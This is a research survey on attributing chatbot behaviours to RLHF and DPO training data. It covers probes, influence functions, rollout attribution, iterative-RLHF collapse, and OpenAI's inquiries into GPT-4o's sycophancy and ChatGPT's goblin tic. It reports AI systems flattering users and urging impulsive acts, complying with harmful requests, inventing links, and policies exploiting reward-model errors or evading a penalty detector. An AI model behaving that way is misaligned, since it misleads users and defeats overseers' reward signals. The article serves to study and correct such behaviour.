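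With only 3,000 comparisons removed, the probe was the weakest of the three methods, reducing harmful responses by 33%, against 51% for the gradient method and 54% for the AI judge. This matters to a developer who wants to read the flagged comparisons before acting on them, since 30,000 is too many to read. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that gradients measure a local sensitivity that becomes noisy further down the ranking, whereas similarity of meaning stays reliable. That may be right, but the results are too erratic to establish it. The gradient method did worse after removing 30,000 comparisons than after removing 12,000, and swapping 12,000 labels chosen by the probe helped less than swapping random ones. The reported margins of error account for the choice of test prompts but not for randomness in training, so a gap of about a point between methods could be chance.

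### What the probe costs

Ranking the whole dataset with the probe took about 12 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the AI judge. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, the company's own account of the work, describes this as a tenth of the cost "once the probe is trained". That figure excludes finding the 150 prompts, which meant sampling 100 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, with and without a formatting instruction, from two models. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million responses. At the price per response implied by the AI judge's $500, the scoring alone would cost about $2,000, although short refusals would be cheaper to score. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, so the probe is still cheaper than that method. For a single investigation, asking an AI judge to read the data may well be the cheapest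 option, if the investigator can describe the problem to it.

Because the problem can be hard to describe, Xiao and Aranguri also tried measuring how similar random user prompts were to random comparisons, then grouping those with similar patterns of similarity. From these groups, they found that DPO had taught the model to put more text in bold, answer greetings at greater length and comply with more harmful requests. Follow-up counts confirmed the first two, with bold markers rising from about 1 to 6 per response. A person still has to work out what the members of each group have in common, and Goodfire doesn't claim that this procedure alone would have found the effect of formatting instructions.

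### Tracing a behaviour to a data source

Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether some of the 20 models that wrote the OLMo 2 responses had contributed more than their share. They calculated what percentage of each model's preferred responses appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked comparisons. They then removed every comparison containing a response from the four models with the highest percentages, which were GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and two versions of InternLM 2.5. In the best case, harmful responses fell to 1.2%, an 84% reduction by Goodfire's figure, with no loss on the mathematics test.

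That result came from a variant of the probe that scores each comparison by its closest match among the 150 individual differences instead of by their average. The ordinary probe selected a somewhat different four models, and dropping those brought the rate down to 2.3%. None of the four models the AI judge selected were in the best set, but dropping them still brought the rate down to 3.0%.

These results don't show that GPT-4o and the other three models were uniquely responsible. Dropping them removed at least 92,000 comparisons, about a quarter of the data, and there was no control in which four random models were dropped. The differences between models were also not large. Under the ordinary probe, 1.9% of the most over-represented model's preferred responses were in the top 3,000, compared with an average of 0.8%.

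The source of training data can matter even when no individual item is bad. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) points out that developers assemble training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one thing, and that models also learn accidental correlations between them. Its tool traces such failures to patterns in the data used for Tülu 3. For example, if a collection of fashion questions happened to be the only one written in a relaxed tone, a model could learn to treat every question about clothes as casual.

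### What RLHF would add

The OLMo 2 experiment is the closest described so far to a complete retraining test, but it used DPO, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model or rollouts. Xiao and Aranguri acknowledge that they have not tested the method on RLHF.

To carry the method over, an investigator would first have to train one reward model with the flagged comparisons and another without them, then check whether removing them shrinks the reward gap between complying and refusing. It isn't obvious whether the probe should be built from the reward model's activations or the policy's, since the two can be different networks, and a difference that is clear in one may be faint in the other.

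RLHF can reinforce a behaviour only if the policy produces it. DPO raised the probability of compliant responses written by other models, whether or not OLMo 2 would have written them. In RLHF, a policy that almost always refuses would seldom sample a compliant response, so the same comparisons might do much less damage, or more if the reward for complying were very high. Only rerunning reinforcement learning on both reward models, with several random seeds, would show which happens.

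### Describing comparisons in words

After ranking the comparisons, the developer still has to work out what the top ones have in common. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead start with the whole dataset and describe in words what it rewards, without choosing the features in advance.

They convert each response into a vector with a standard text-embedding model and subtract one response's vector from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild vectors from a few reusable parts, then approximates each difference as

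e(y_A) − e(y_B) ≈ z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + z₃₂u₃₂,

where the u's are 32 directions learned from the dataset and only about four of the z's are nonzero for a typical pair. A language model reads five pairs with a large value of z_j and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard it if its judgements don't correlate with z_j.

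Nothing up to this point uses the raters' choices. The features describe what a dataset is able to teach. To find out what raters did prefer, Movva and colleagues fit

P(y_A beats y_B) = σ( α + β_j z_j + γℓ ),

where ℓ is the difference in word count, so that a feature gets no credit merely for making responses longer. With so few features, predictions of raters' choices achieved about two-thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing. As a further check, Movva and colleagues looked at explanations that raters had written for some of their choices. About 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive ones.

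They applied this to seven public datasets, leaving out questions with objectively correct answers. Raters in nearly all the datasets preferred structured formatting and direct answers, but many other preferences depended on who was rating. Jokes, for example, helped a response on Reddit but hurt it in Anthropic's data. The strongest effect in Chatbot Arena was that refusing lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, even though many of the refusals were appropriate replies to toxic requests. Developers commonly mix these datasets, which trains a single reward model on contradictory preferences.

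Movva and colleagues then swapped the labels of up to 1,000 Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained a small reward model. Its accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, and its other scores hardly changed. This is a strong effect for so few labels, and it fits the earlier experiments that planted a preference for formatting with a few hundred pairs. But they didn't train a policy with the retrained model, so the result shows only that the reward model changed.

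The feature descriptions can also suggest the wrong reason for a preference. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. Movva and colleagues read the examples, and the likely explanation was that sustainability had nothing to do with what users had asked. A general dislike of sustainability would also be surprising, since most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to penalize mentions of sustainability, even in an answer to someone who asked about it.

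### Do the patterns predict what a policy learns?

Movva and colleagues' method embeds the responses without the prompt. Including the prompt didn't improve predictions, but it could matter for tracing a behaviour to its training data. Without it, a feature for casual clothes would mix examples about weekend trips with examples about job interviews, unless the responses mentioned the occasion.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, include the prompt in their analysis and also check their predictions against a trained policy. They apply a sparse autoencoder to the language model's own activations and group related features. For each kind of prompt, they calculate how much more strongly a group of features appears in preferred responses than in rejected ones, then subtract the same difference for all other prompts. A large positive value for casual clothes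 on interview prompts would predict that training will make interview advice more casual. In a second version, they start from features of the responses and look for regions of the data where raters favour them.

They made such predictions for Dolci, the public preference dataset behind Olmo 3, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on it with DPO and compared the model's responses before and after. The predictions based on response features explained 90% of the variation in how much the features changed. Those for particular kinds of prompt explained only 58%, probably because many kinds make up only about 0.1% of the data. They predicted that Dolci would teach models to comply with unsafe requests, and the model did become less safe on standard tests. They also predicted flattery in response to speculative physics and extra links in replies on sensitive subjects. Most of those links turned out to be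 invented.

Predicting a behaviour was easier than preventing it. Bhalla and colleagues found examples of objectionable fan fiction in the comparisons and filtered them out, but DPO still made the behaviour somewhat more common. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data. They attribute the increase to other comparisons, which they think amplified a behaviour the model already had. For three of the four narrow behaviours they tried to suppress, including the flattery about physics, the improvement was too small to rule out chance.

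Another approach keeps the data unchanged but changes the reward to r(x, y) − λs(x, y), where s measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted feature. In DPO experiments on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, this worked well for safety, and a larger λ could do more than undo the harm. In RLHF, a developer could subtract the same term from the reward model's score, though the policy might learn to avoid whatever s detects while keeping the behaviour.

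### Measuring influence on a concept

The probe and the readable features both rely on resemblance or correlation. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) combines a probe with influence functions. It estimates a training item's effect on f = v · a(x, y), the strength of a concept such as malice in the model's activations, rather than its effect on one particular answer.

They also show how faster methods follow from this. If one replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignores how the network's parameters link one text to another, the estimate becomes roughly

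v · [ a(x_i, y_i) − a(x_i, ŷ_i) ],

where y_i is the training response and ŷ_i is what the model would have written itself. Xiao and Aranguri's score has nearly the same form, with the rejected response in place of ŷ_i and a division by the lengths of the vectors. Their probe can therefore be seen as a very rough influence estimate, one that takes no account of what the rest of the data teaches.

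To test how much worse the faster methods perform, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned small models on datasets in which half the examples were flawed, for instance with bad medical advice or arithmetic mistakes. Such training can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. Removing the examples with the highest Concept Influence reduced this effect more than removing those chosen by ordinary influence functions. The faster methods did about as well as Concept Influence when the flawed examples resembled the malicious answers, as with medical advice. With arithmetic, where the flawed examples look nothing like the malicious answers, the simplest method sometimes failed completely. However, it took only 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with nearly 20 minutes for Concept Influence.

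This suggests that a probe is more trustworthy when the training data resembles the behaviour it caused, as the OLMo 2 comparisons that favoured compliance did. If a preference for chatty answers about tax had made the interview advice more casual, a probe for casual clothes would probably miss the tax comparisons. But Kowal and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, so nobody has tried Concept Influence on comparisons or a reward model.

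### What a developer can do with each explanation

Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from recommending casual clothes for interviews. A probe's ranked list gives them comparisons to delete or relabel, and they can easily test the effect by retraining. But the list could contain thousands of comparisons, and deleting them doesn't teach the model anything about interviews. A pattern described in words, such as "raters prefer relaxed outfits, whatever the occasion", shows the developer that they should collect comparisons about formal occasions in which the formal answer wins. It also lets them decide to keep the preference where it is fine, such as for weekend trips. Tracing the problem to a source, perhaps one model or one set of rater guidelines, is most useful for planning the next round of data collection. Removing all the data from that source to fix the current model would also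 discard many good comparisons.

The named pattern is the easiest of these to act on, but also the easiest to get wrong. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, the model often used less of the other kinds too, because many of their detectors responded to style in general. Similarly, a pattern named "casual clothes" could actually be "short, friendly answers". If the two usually occur together, comparisons alone may not separate them.

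One could ask the raters what influenced their choices. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) have a language model list reasons for choosing each option, condense these into 10 or 15 named dimensions, and show people what their choice seems to imply. People can then correct that interpretation, for example by saying that the formality of the clothes did not affect their decision. In experiments on moral dilemmas and on films, with about 450 people each, such corrections improved predictions of people's other choices. Chatbot responses may be harder to describe this way, since the named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between them, compared with 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

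## Tracing causes through the reinforcement learning stage

Removing the trouser comparison would probably change the reward model only slightly, but reinforcement learning could turn this into a large change in the chatbot's answers, or almost none. The policy is trained on responses it generates itself, called rollouts. A small change in the rewards makes the policy slightly different after one round of training, so it generates different responses in the next round, and these affect everything it learns afterwards. Ordinary attribution methods assume that removing one item leaves the rest of the data unchanged, which is true of a fixed set of comparisons but not of rollouts.

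### What the reward model alone can't show

Write ω for the reward model's parameters, θ_T for the policy's parameters after T rounds of reinforcement learning, and ε for a little extra weight on one comparison. By the chain rule, the comparison's effect on the log-probability of a response is

d log π_T(y|x) / dε = ∇_θ log π_T(y|x) · (dθ_T/dω) · (dω/dε).

The first factor is an ordinary gradient of the policy. The middle factor, dθ_T/dω, is how the entire reinforcement learning run responds to a change in the reward model. Methods that examine only the reward model leave this factor out. The last factor is how far the comparison moves the reward model, which an influence function estimates.

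If training reached the best policy under the RLHF objective, nobody would need to follow the run. Differentiating the exact solution gives

d log π*(y|x) / dε = (1/β) [ dr(x, y)/dε − average of dr(x, y′)/dε ],

where the average is over the policy's own responses y′. A comparison then makes a response more likely if it raises that response's reward by more than it raises the rewards of the policy's responses on average.

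Real runs stop before the policy reaches its optimum, so the result depends on the path training takes. Suppose a policy initially recommends leggings 1% of the time and formal clothes otherwise, the reward model prefers leggings, and there is no KL penalty. Training takes many tiny steps, without sampling noise, and ends when the policy recommends leggings 50% of the time. Suppose also that removing some comparisons from the reward model's training data shrinks the reward gap by 10%, and a new policy is trained for the same number of steps. If it learns from the old run's rollouts with the new scores, it ends up recommending leggings 39% of the time. If it samples its own rollouts, as it would in reality, it ends up at only 12%. This is because leggings answers spread slowly while they are rare. In the original run, they rose from 12% to 50% in the last tenth of training, and with the smaller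 gap, training ends before that rise.

### Attribution within one round

One way to avoid the problem is to study a single round of training, in which the rollouts are already fixed. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this for PPO. It scores each rollout by the similarity between the gradient of the rollout's training objective and the gradient of some quantity f, summed over the updates that use the rollout. A positive score means the rollout pushed f up.

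There are two versions of f. The first, for explaining a particular action, is the action's log-probability, which here would be log π(y|x) for the leggings answer. The second, for explaining how well the policy is learning, is the product of log π(y|x) and the advantage, averaged over responses from the policy at the start of the round. Raising this average makes better-than-average responses more likely.

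Most of their experiments used small games and simulations. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, the rollouts that harmed learning most tended to have wrong advantages, such as a positive one for a step away from the goal. In a driving simulator, they traced the decision to slow down behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records came from all sorts of traffic, and showed the car slowing down and getting a positive advantage, or doing something else and getting a negative one. Later, the most influential records came mainly from situations similar to the one being traced. If language models learn in a similar way, the rollouts that first made a chatbot's advice more casual may have had nothing to do with clothes.

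Hu and colleagues also built a filter on these scores. After each round of data collection, it discards rollouts that work against learning. The model trains on the rest, and the improved policy is used to collect the next batch. They tested the filter by training GPT-Neo 2.7B, an old model, to continue short prompts without toxic language. Each round had 256 rollouts of 30 tokens. The filter discarded about half of them, which cut the time per round from 88 seconds to 45. Filtered training matched the performance of ordinary PPO in a third as many rounds and 17% of the time. It went on to reach a higher reward, still in much less time than PPO took, and produced less toxic text on different prompts according to a different classifier.

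The experiment uses a training algorithm similar to RLHF's, but the reward came from a hate-speech classifier, so there were no comparisons to trace. The filter also relies on the reward being correct. If a reward model overrated mentions of leggings, the filter would tend to discard the rollouts that made such mentions less likely. The log-probability version of f is the relevant one for explaining a bad answer, but the language-model experiment didn't use it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning, so a rollout's score doesn't predict what would have happened without it.

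### Following a rollout into later rounds

A rollout that looks harmful in its own round may help later. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the same research group, therefore measures influence on a target built from later rollouts, which a better policy generated. It defines a rollout's effect using leave-one-out under fixed rollouts, which means removing the rollout and repeating the later training on the recorded batches. This isolates how the missing update affects later updates, but ignores how the changed policy would have responded differently to later prompts. In the leggings example, freezing the rollouts gave 39% instead of 12%.

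Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, which appeared in October, include both effects. Let Δ be the change in the policy's parameters caused by removing a rollout. Each later update turns it into

Δ_new = (I − ηH) Δ + B Δ_start,

where η is the learning rate, H is the Hessian of the loss on that batch, and Δ_start is the value of Δ when the round began. The first term carries the change forward on unchanged rollouts. The second adds the effect of sampling from a changed policy, with B measuring how the update shifts as some rollouts become more likely than others.

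They prove a limit on how much the sampling term can matter relative to the first term, which grows with the number of rounds. The proof assumes a learning rate that falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds since the removal. They also tested the estimates by removing data and retraining with fresh rollouts. For two simulated robots, Ant and HalfCheetah, they removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times for each. For the frozen-lake game, they removed single records. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual effects over two rounds.

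| Estimate | Ant | HalfCheetah | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient similarity | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Later rollouts fixed | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Later rollouts allowed to change | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

The sampling term made no difference for the robots, and Liu, Tang and colleagues conclude that one can often drop it. It seems to have helped in the frozen-lake game, although the two lower correlations there are very uncertain. I am cautious about extending the robot result to language models, where a run may last hundreds of rounds and a rare kind of answer may become common. Correlations of about 0.2 are also low for identifying which records mattered.

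Liu, Tang and colleagues ran a toxicity experiment like Hu and colleagues'. Removing rollouts by their estimated effect over two rounds made training more than three times as fast as ordinary PPO and twice as fast as the one-round filter. But they set both filters to a discard ratio of 10% to match them, which removed much of the one-round filter's advantage, since that had come from halving the training data. They didn't check the language model's influence scores by retraining.

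Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, shows why fixed rollouts can mislead. The effect of an observation, when the learner goes on to collect new data, equals its average effect on recorded data plus

Σ (change in the probability of a continuation) × (quality of the final policy after it),

where a continuation is one possible sequence of later data. Rege proves that no amount of information about recorded data determines this sum in general, because two environments can agree on all of it and still respond differently to a changed learner. The two kinds of effect can even have opposite signs. In a problem with two options and two rounds, an observation can look harmful on fixed data and yet improve the final policy once the learner is free to choose again.

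For a fixed number of rounds, the gap shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as no option is close to certain or impossible. The leggings example takes tiny steps, but so many that its gap stays large.

Rege also identifies a case where recorded data is enough in principle. If the learner affects later data only through its own choices, one can reweight each recorded continuation by how much more likely the changed policy was to produce it than the original. Ordinary RLHF seems to meet this condition, since the prompts come from a fixed list and the reward model stays the same. However, each weight is a product over all later rollouts, so with thousands of rollouts a few recorded runs would dominate the estimate, and a developer normally has only one run.

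### Relabelling the rollouts that matter

A developer who can't trace a bad answer to old comparisons may still be able to correct the reward model where the policy relies on it. *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to choose which rollouts should get a new label.

1. Train several reward models on the same comparisons, then train a policy on their average score and save its rollouts.
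2. Keep the half of the rollouts on which the reward models disagree most.
3. Of these, keep the half with the most influence on the policy, measured by gradient similarity to good responses from a validation set.
4. Have GPT-4 score each remaining response from 1 to 5, and convert the scores to each reward model's own scale.
5. Fine-tune the reward models on the new scores and train the policy again.

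In a test with three small reward models built on Gemma 2B, a larger reward model scored the final policy's helpful responses 0.83 on average when the refinement used rollouts selected by both disagreement and influence. The average was 0.69 when the refinement used a random quarter of the rollouts, and 0.62 for ordinary PPO. Selecting by disagreement or influence alone also worked less well.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the validation responses came from the test part of Anthropic's dataset and the evaluation used the same dataset. The advantage over random selection was smaller on Arena-Hard, a separate benchmark, where the method scored 13.6 points and random selection scored 11.8.

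Checking for disagreement also catches only some errors. If all three reward models had learned from dozens of comparisons that casual clothes suit any occasion, they would all give leggings a high score, and the second step would discard the answer. The method is better suited to responses unlike anything in the comparisons. It doesn't identify the comparisons that caused a wrong score, but this may be unnecessary, since new labels can correct the score whatever its cause.

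### Old comparisons and a changed policy

As the policy changes, it may stop writing the kinds of responses that appear in the comparisons. This could make the reward model less accurate, since Razin and colleagues found that reward models were more accurate on the policy's own responses when trained on comparisons between those responses.

Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried to keep the reward model relevant without collecting new labels. They paused training, had the policy answer the prompts from about 75,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, and measured how closely each answer matched the style of the two responses in the comparison. They then fine-tuned the reward model on the 2,000 closest comparisons and resumed PPO. They did this twice, with four different rules for what counts as close. The policy was GPT-2 Medium, which has only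 345 million parameters.

Between 29% and 49% of the prompts selected the first time were not selected the second time. This suggests that old comparisons lose relevance as the policy changes, though part of the turnover may be chance. The policy samples its answers, so repeating the selection with an unchanged policy would probably also produce a somewhat different set. Krishna and Sahoo don't report how large that difference would be.

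The policies' performance gives more direct evidence. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared 1,000 pairs of answers for each result. Against a policy whose reward model was trained on 2,000 random comparisons, the four versions won 50% to 56% of the time after the first round and 53% to 59% after the second. Against one whose reward model was trained on all 75,000, they won 36% to 40% of the time after the first round. After the second, two versions won 55% of the time and the other two 41%. So a comparison close to the current policy seems more useful than a random one, but the distant ones still help considerably.

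A comparison's importance therefore depends on when in training one measures it. Comparisons of simple, one-line replies could have set the policy's direction early on, but a search that starts from the final leggings answer would rank them low because they have little in common with it.

### When the policy's outputs become the next comparisons

Developers often repeat the whole procedure, collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses and training a new reward model on them. The policy then influences its own future reward, because its responses determine what the next reward model learns about. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and takes the follower's reply into account. The policy, with parameters θ, is the leader. The reward model is the follower,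 and ω*(θ) is what its parameters become after training on the policy's responses. If J is the RLHF objective, its full gradient is

dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂ω) · (dω*/dθ).

PPO follows only the first term, as if the reward model would never change. Gauthier and colleagues show that following both terms is equivalent to ordinary training on the reward

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y),

where I(x, y) is the influence function for adding the response to the reward model's data, and g is the gradient of the policy's average reward with respect to ω. The mathematics used to trace an answer back to past data here predicts what a response will do to future rewards.

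They argue that leaving out the second term can cause what they call alignment collapse, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and retraining on the resulting responses strengthens those errors. This can happen even when the labels are accurate. In their experiments with small networks, collapse was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's real preferences, so that correcting it in one place could make it worse in another.

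Their correction, foresighted policy optimization, adds γ times the missing term to the reward, where γ sets its strength. The exact term requires an inverse Hessian, so they replace that matrix with the identity and g with the gradient of the response's own reward. If U is the response's true value and the reward model learns by predicting it, the term becomes

−( r(x, y) − U(x, y) ) ‖∇_ω r(x, y)‖².

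This penalises responses that the reward model overrates, especially where its score is easy to change. U is unknown, so a second version uses the change in the response's score between the last two reward models. If the score fell, the response was probably overrated. For comparisons, both versions use how overconfident the reward model is that one response beats another.

The approximation may be safer than the exact term. The exact term gives a bonus to any response whose label will raise the rewards of the policy's other responses. A policy that mostly gives casual advice might get this bonus by writing poor formal answers, so that raters reject them and the next reward model gives formal answers lower scores. The approximate term includes only a response's effect on its own score, which removes that incentive.

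In a ten-dimensional toy problem with a known best answer, ordinary training approached the answer and then drifted away. Training with a correction that used the true values reached the answer.

In a language-model experiment, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy generated eight responses, the reward model selected one for the policy to imitate, and a frozen copy of Llama supplied preference labels for retraining the reward model. Another AI model then judged the final policies' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The version that used the frozen model's preferences to compute the correction beat ordinary training 440 to 256, with 121 ties. The version that used only changes in the reward model won 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

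The first result is hard to attribute to foresight, because the corrected method used the source of the labels when choosing responses and ordinary training did not. Choosing responses directly by that source's preferences might have worked just as well. The second comparison is fairer, but the advantage is small and the significance test doesn't account for differences between training runs. The advantage also doesn't show that ordinary training had collapsed.

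When a model is trained in several rounds, the cause of a bad answer may lie in an earlier round. A habit learned from the first round's comparisons can shape both answers in a third-round comparison, so deleting the later comparison could reduce the habit even though the habit began earlier. A model's outputs can also be reused as training examples to imitate, as happened with ChatGPT's goblins. An investigator therefore needs to know which version of the model wrote each response in the data.

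### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

No published study appears to have removed a single comparison, retrained the reward model, rerun reinforcement learning with new rollouts and measured how the policy's answers changed. Sun, Guo and colleagues retrained both the reward model and the policy, but they did so after adding new labels for rollouts, and they measured overall quality. The experiments that planted a few hundred comparisons favouring bold text and lists did trace the effect of changing the comparisons through to a policy, but the cause was known in advance.

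Testing a single comparison might not be informative anyway. Liu, Tang and colleagues removed thousands of their simulated robots' training records at a time because the effect of one record was usually too small to distinguish from the randomness of training. The effect of one comparison among 44,800 would probably be just as hard to detect. A more realistic test would remove all the comparisons that a method identifies as causes of casual interview advice, then repeat both stages of training with several seeds. Removing a random set of comparisons would serve as the control.

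## How OpenAI traced flattery and goblins in ChatGPT

A company that trains a chatbot can examine evidence that outsiders can't, including the rollouts, each separate reward and earlier versions of the model. OpenAI has published accounts of using such evidence to try to explain two of ChatGPT's habits. It withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within days but never established which part of the update caused the flattery. A year later, it traced ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to one reward.

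### The update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The model praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed the problem. That night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

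OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted that week, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin" and much preferred the longer post of 2 May.

In that second post, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One was the additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

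Suppose, for example, that a user announces a plan to wear leggings to an interview, and the primary reward scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one. At β = 0.5, the best policy multiplies the odds of the frank answer by e², or 7.4, relative to the reference policy. Now add a second reward, based on clicks, that scores the flattering answer 1.5 points higher. The flattering answer now scores 0.5 higher in total, and the multiplier drops to 0.37. The odds of a frank answer have fallen by a factor of 20, but the primary reward's training data has not changed, so searching it would not reveal the cause.

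Clicks are also harder to trace than comparisons, because a click usually rates only one answer, and the user may never have seen a more candid one. OpenAI doesn't explain how it turned clicks into a reward.

OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It thought the clicks had "likely" amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. It was least sure about memory, which had made flattery worse in some cases, because it had no evidence of a broad effect.

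Restoring the old version brought back more balanced answers, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the flattery. To identify the cause, OpenAI would have had to train versions that each left out one change, and it reports no such experiment. The changes may have done harm only in combination, since OpenAI says each had looked beneficial individually. But a single change could also have caused the flattery unnoticed, because OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy at the time.

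### Why the tests missed it

The new model generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the measures it uses in such trials, and this update had trained the model on the same kind of clicks. The trial was therefore likely to go well whether or not the model's advice had improved.

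Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because of positive signals from users, and later admitted this was the wrong decision. It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let personality problems block a launch. Neither post gives the rate of flattering answers before and after the update, so it is hard to tell how large the effect was.

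### Counting goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is about ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins, which is much easier to count than flattery. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

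These figures link the increase to a release, but not to anything in the model's training. Users might have started asking about goblins more often. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rate, and a very rare word could nearly triple in frequency and still be rare. At the time, the company didn't find the numbers especially alarming.

A few months later, GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase, and OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" personality added a system prompt that told the model to be a playful and wise mentor and undercut pretension through playful language. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

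OpenAI argues that a broad internet trend would have spread more evenly. This is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out a narrower trend. People who write in a nerdy style may mention goblins more, in which case the prompt could have led the model to use a word it had learned in pretraining, without any reward for it. People who choose the Nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI could see where to look from the concentration of mentions under the Nerdy prompt, but this didn't explain the third of mentions that came from responses without that prompt.

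### Comparing rollouts from the same task

Since goblins seemed to become more common with each release, OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare rollouts that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts from the same task that didn't. For a reward signal k, one can write such a comparison as

G_k = average over tasks of [ mean of r_k with creature words − mean of r_k without them ].

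Comparing responses within a task cancels the arbitrary offset that each prompt adds to the reward, and it stops tasks about fantasy games from distorting the result. It also measures the gap on responses the policy itself produced. If the total reward is a weighted sum of several signals, multiplying each G_k by its weight gives that signal's contribution to the total gap.

The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This is the investigation's most informative finding because it connects ChatGPT's habit of using these words to a reward that could have reinforced it.

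The 76.2% figure counts datasets in which the gap was positive, however small, and OpenAI does not report the size of the gaps or the number of datasets. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, with 16 positive. If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, at least 16 of 21 datasets would have a positive gap about 1% of the time. A chance result is somewhat more likely than that because OpenAI picked this signal from among others. Even small gaps could still matter a great deal if the KL penalty was weak.

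A positive gap also doesn't show that the word itself earned the reward. Suppose the reward ignores goblins, and one task has eight rollouts, of which four are playful and score 2 and four are plain and score 0. If three of the playful rollouts mention a goblin, the rollouts with goblins average 2 and the others average 0.4, a gap of 1.6. Training would still make goblins more common, because they appear in the playful rollouts that it reinforces. To test whether the word itself raised the score, OpenAI could have replaced "goblin" with a plainer word in each rollout and scored it again, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote responses to isolate jargon. The post doesn't mention such a test.

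OpenAI could have used the same method on GPT-4o a year earlier, sorting its rollouts for each prompt into flattering and frank ones and comparing the two groups' scores under the click-based reward and, separately, under the primary reward. This would have taken more work than searching for a word, because a person or another model would have had to judge which answers were flattering. But it would have tested directly whether the click-based reward gave flattering answers higher scores. The 2025 posts don't report any such test.

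### How the goblins left the Nerdy personality

The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out why goblins also appeared elsewhere, OpenAI tracked how often responses mentioned them with and without that prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 1 in 100 responses to 3 in 100 with the prompt, they would also have roughly tripled without it, perhaps from 1 in 8,000 to 3 in 8,000.

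When a rare word's frequency rises by the same proportion in both conditions, its log-probability has risen by about the same amount in both. This would be expected if training changed parameters that all prompts share and the model never learned to limit goblins to Nerdy conversations. OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" the habit transferred from Nerdy training. That seems the most likely explanation, but another cause in the same training run, such as a second reward that favored creatures less strongly, could also have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would have tested this.

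OpenAI also found that a tic one model learned through reward can pass to a later model through imitation, because some rollouts become SFT data. The later model then uses the tic more readily in its own rollouts, which may be reused in turn. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

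The search found examples mentioning goblins in GPT-5.5's SFT data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's habit came from imitating them. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the data mentioned goblins. The search result also means that a check against the reference policy could mislead here, since the SFT model may already have talked about goblins because of a reward used on an earlier model.

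### What made the reward favour creatures?

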